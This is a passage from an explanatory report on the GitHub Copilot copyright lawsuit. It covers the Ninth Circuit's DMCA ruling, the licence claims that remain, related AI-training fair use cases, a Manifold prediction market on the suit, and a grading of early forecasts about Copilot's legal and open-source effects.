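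The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also supported the companies, although it often opposes large technology firms. EFF (2025) had argued that the plaintiffs wanted the DMCA to apply whenever CMI was missing from a new work. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the ruling a win for internet users and programmers. Reda had similarly warned five years earlier that broader copyright would hurt programmers. The Authors Guild and groups of publishers supported the plaintiffs.

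The plaintiffs had 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. By early December 2026, no such request or new district court order had been reported. They have until 15 December to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### What is left of the case, and what nobody has decided

Two claims remain in the district court. The plaintiffs claim that all the defendants broke the open-source licences, and that GitHub also broke a contract by selling licensed code. Even if the plaintiffs win, the payout may be small. The judge has ruled out punitive damages and any claim to the companies' profits, and losing credit for code the author gave away is hard to value in money.

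No court in the case has decided whether training needs a licence. The plaintiffs raised the issue several times, but each time the courts had a reason not to rule on it.

1. The original complaint said that Copilot's output broke the licences. The 2023 order notes that it didn't actually allege that training on the code broke them.
2. In the second version, the plaintiffs claimed under state law that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves by training on licensed code. The judge held that this was really a copyright claim, which only federal copyright law can handle, and dismissed it. The plaintiffs hadn't made a copyright claim.
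3. On appeal, the input theory was a way to attack the preparation of the training data, and the court found that the plaintiffs had forfeited it.

GitHub might also already have permission, because its terms of service let it copy, analyse and store uploaded code to provide and improve its service. But people often upload code written by others, and they can't grant rights they don't have.

Judges in other cases have started to rule on AI training, with different results. In California, a judge held that it was fair for Meta to train its AI on books by 13 authors. The authors want to appeal, and argue that judges are already reaching different answers, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. On 29 September 2026, less than two weeks after the Copilot ruling, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that AI training by the legal research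 startup ROSS Intelligence was not fair use. ROSS plans to ask for a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning on generative AI soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

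In one of those cases, music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying 499 song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the Copilot ruling against them the day after it came out. Anthropic used it only against their DMCA claim. The publishers also claim infringement, so their case could produce the fair use ruling that the Copilot case couldn't.

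### How a prediction market handles a case with no answer

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, set up the market *Will the GitHub Copilot Litigation Succeed?* on Manifold, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events with play money. The market is mainly about whether a company needs a licence for the data that its model learns from. Its share price, which is meant to work like a probability, was 12% in May 2025 and 10% a year later. The number of traders rose only from 123 to 124 in between, so the two-point fall is weak evidence of a change in opinion.

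The rules cover most of the ways the case could end.

| How the case ends | The market resolves | Has a court answered the question? |
|---|---|---|
| After appeals, a court rules that Copilot needs a licence to its training data | Yes | Yes |
| After appeals, a court rules that it doesn't | No | Yes |
| The plaintiffs drop the suit | No | No |
| The two sides settle and Copilot is still running six months later | No | No |
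| The two sides settle and Copilot stops within six months | Yes | No |
| GitHub withdraws Copilot voluntarily | Yes | No |
| The court never rules on this claim | N/A | No |
| The case is unresolved after five years | N/A | No |

"N/A" cancels the market and returns the traders' stakes. A trader who thinks there is an 80% chance of N/A, an 18% chance of No and a 2% chance of Yes should therefore pay 10%, because Yes is a tenth of the cases in which anyone wins or loses. A trader who sees no chance of N/A and a 10% chance of Yes should pay the same. The price alone therefore doesn't show how likely the court is to decide that training needs a licence.

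The five years run out in late 2027. The appeal on the DMCA question took almost 21 months after the Ninth Circuit accepted it. A second appeal of that length could finish by November 2027 only if the district court had decided the contract claims by about February 2026, when the first appeal was still pending. A final ruling on training before the deadline is therefore very unlikely. The market will probably resolve N/A, but if the plaintiffs drop the case or settle, it will most likely resolve No.

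If the market resolves No, a price of 10% will give the traders an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though no court will have ruled on the legal question. If it resolves N/A, they will get no score.

Kaufman changed the rules after trading had started. A trader asked how the question would resolve if GitHub retrained Copilot only on code it had permission to use. Kaufman thought retraining would be strong evidence that GitHub expected to lose, so he edited the question to count it as Yes. The change was sensible, but people who had already traded now held shares in a slightly different question.

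The surviving licence claim concerns what Copilot produces. A 2024 comment on the market, posted after Judge Tigar's last ruling, instead said that the key claim, whether training requires a licence, was "still standing". If the plaintiffs win the surviving claim because a few suggestions lacked attribution, Kaufman would have to decide whether that means Copilot needs a licence "in normal operation", and the market's rules don't cover this case.

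### Company bans, indemnities and filters

The ban that Butterick expected didn't happen. In February 2026 he wrote that his prediction "has not come true". By late 2023, most of the organizations Gartner surveyed were already piloting or using code assistants. Some large companies, including Samsung, restricted AI tools that year, but mainly because they feared employees would paste company secrets into them.

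Butterick's reasoning assumed that customers would carry the legal risk. In 2022 he wrote that nobody could expect Microsoft to give its users a blanket indemnity, a promise to cover their legal costs. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output and pay any judgment, as long as they kept the product's filters on. Butterick was right that the promise wouldn't cover everyone, but it covered the companies he had expected to ban the tool. The lawsuit also targeted the vendors, not their customers, so a company that ignored his advice faced little legal risk in practice.

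Butterick had proposed that Copilot show where each piece of code came from and what licence it carried, and GitHub partly did this. Its 2022 filter only hid matches, but in 2023 it began testing a feature that shows users the public projects a suggestion matches, along with their licences. Butterick also wanted Copilot to trace how its training data shaped a suggestion, which the feature doesn't do. It also helps only users, since open-source authors can't make anyone switch it on.

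In spring 2024, two volunteer-run free operating systems, Gentoo (a version of Linux) and NetBSD, barred AI-generated contributions, partly because of copyright. Both projects depend on knowing who wrote their code and under what licence, and no vendor had offered to pay their legal bills. Butterick's prediction that the organizations most careful about licences would refuse the tools proved much more accurate for some volunteer projects than for companies.

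The legal worry has persisted as the tools have changed, and it can now be about a whole program rather than the few lines of a function at issue in 2022. In the same update, Butterick quoted Chris Lattner, a programming-language engineer, on a C compiler written by AI. Lattner thought that two well-known compilers were clearly in the training data and that the AI had "effectively translated large swaths of them".

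### Leaving GitHub, and the health of open source

In mid-2022 the Software Freedom Conservancy called on open-source authors to give up GitHub. Butterick agreed and moved his own projects. He subscribed to one alternative, but it didn't work with some of his software, so he tried a second and then set up his own server. He ran it for about two and a half years, but the maintenance took too much time, so he moved to GitLab, GitHub's best-known competitor. He needed four attempts despite having strong feelings about GitHub and the skill to run a server, which helps explain why most projects stayed.

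A few well-known projects have left GitHub. The developers of Zig, a programming language, moved to Codeberg, a nonprofit host, in late 2025, and complained about GitHub's neglect of its core service and its push for AI. Too few projects have left to slow GitHub's growth, though part of that growth probably comes from the AI agents that some of the departing developers objected to.

Butterick's October 2022 forecast that Copilot would starve open-source communities is harder to judge. It was about whether people would still visit projects, report bugs, answer questions and help out. The volume of public code has not fallen, but in that total a commit to a programmer's own hobby project counts the same as a repair to a library that millions of people use.

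In early 2026, Butterick cited *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, an economic study that supports his view. It argues that AI makes it easier to build on open-source code, but that fewer users engage with the projects directly. Many maintainers earn their living from that engagement, for example by selling support or premium versions to people who read their documentation. If an agent reads the documentation instead, a project can gain users and still lose income. The study concludes that open source can't survive widespread AI adoption if maintainers' income depends entirely on direct engagement with users. This conclusion doesn't cover projects funded in other ways, and large companies pay their own staff to maintain much of the most important open-source code.

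### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Deadline | Reasoning | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reda, 2021: Copilot doesn't infringe copyright | None | Legal argument | Not yet due |
| Butterick, June 2022: software organizations forbid Copilot | "Quickly" | Legal argument | Wrong |
| Butterick, June 2022: lawsuits over AI are inevitable | None | Legal argument | Borne out |
| Butterick, June 2022: rules that trace AI output to its sources, probably in the EU first | None | Legal argument | Partly borne out |
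| Butterick, October 2022: Copilot starves open-source communities | None | Present faults, interested party | Too vague to score |
| Butterick, November 2022: Copilot violates section 1202 | None | Legal argument, interested party | Wrong |
| Manifold traders, May 2026: 10% chance that the suit succeeds | Late 2027 | Mixed | Not yet due |

Reda's claim is precise enough to score, but no court has ruled on whether Copilot infringes copyright. The claim got some indirect support in 2024, when Judge Tigar agreed with the companies that the plaintiffs hadn't shown any exact copies were likely to be more than "short and common boilerplate functions". But Reda was writing mainly about European law, and a European court could reach a different answer.

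Butterick's forecast of lawsuits came true partly because he filed one, although authors and music publishers then sued other AI companies without his help. On regulation, he got the order right but overestimated how far the rules would go. The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train general-purpose models, which is much less than identifying the source of each output.

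This report grades the claim about section 1202 on the output theory, the only version a court has decided. The plaintiffs might still have lost if they had raised the input theory in time, but the grade would then rest on a ruling about what the companies did with the licence notices during training.
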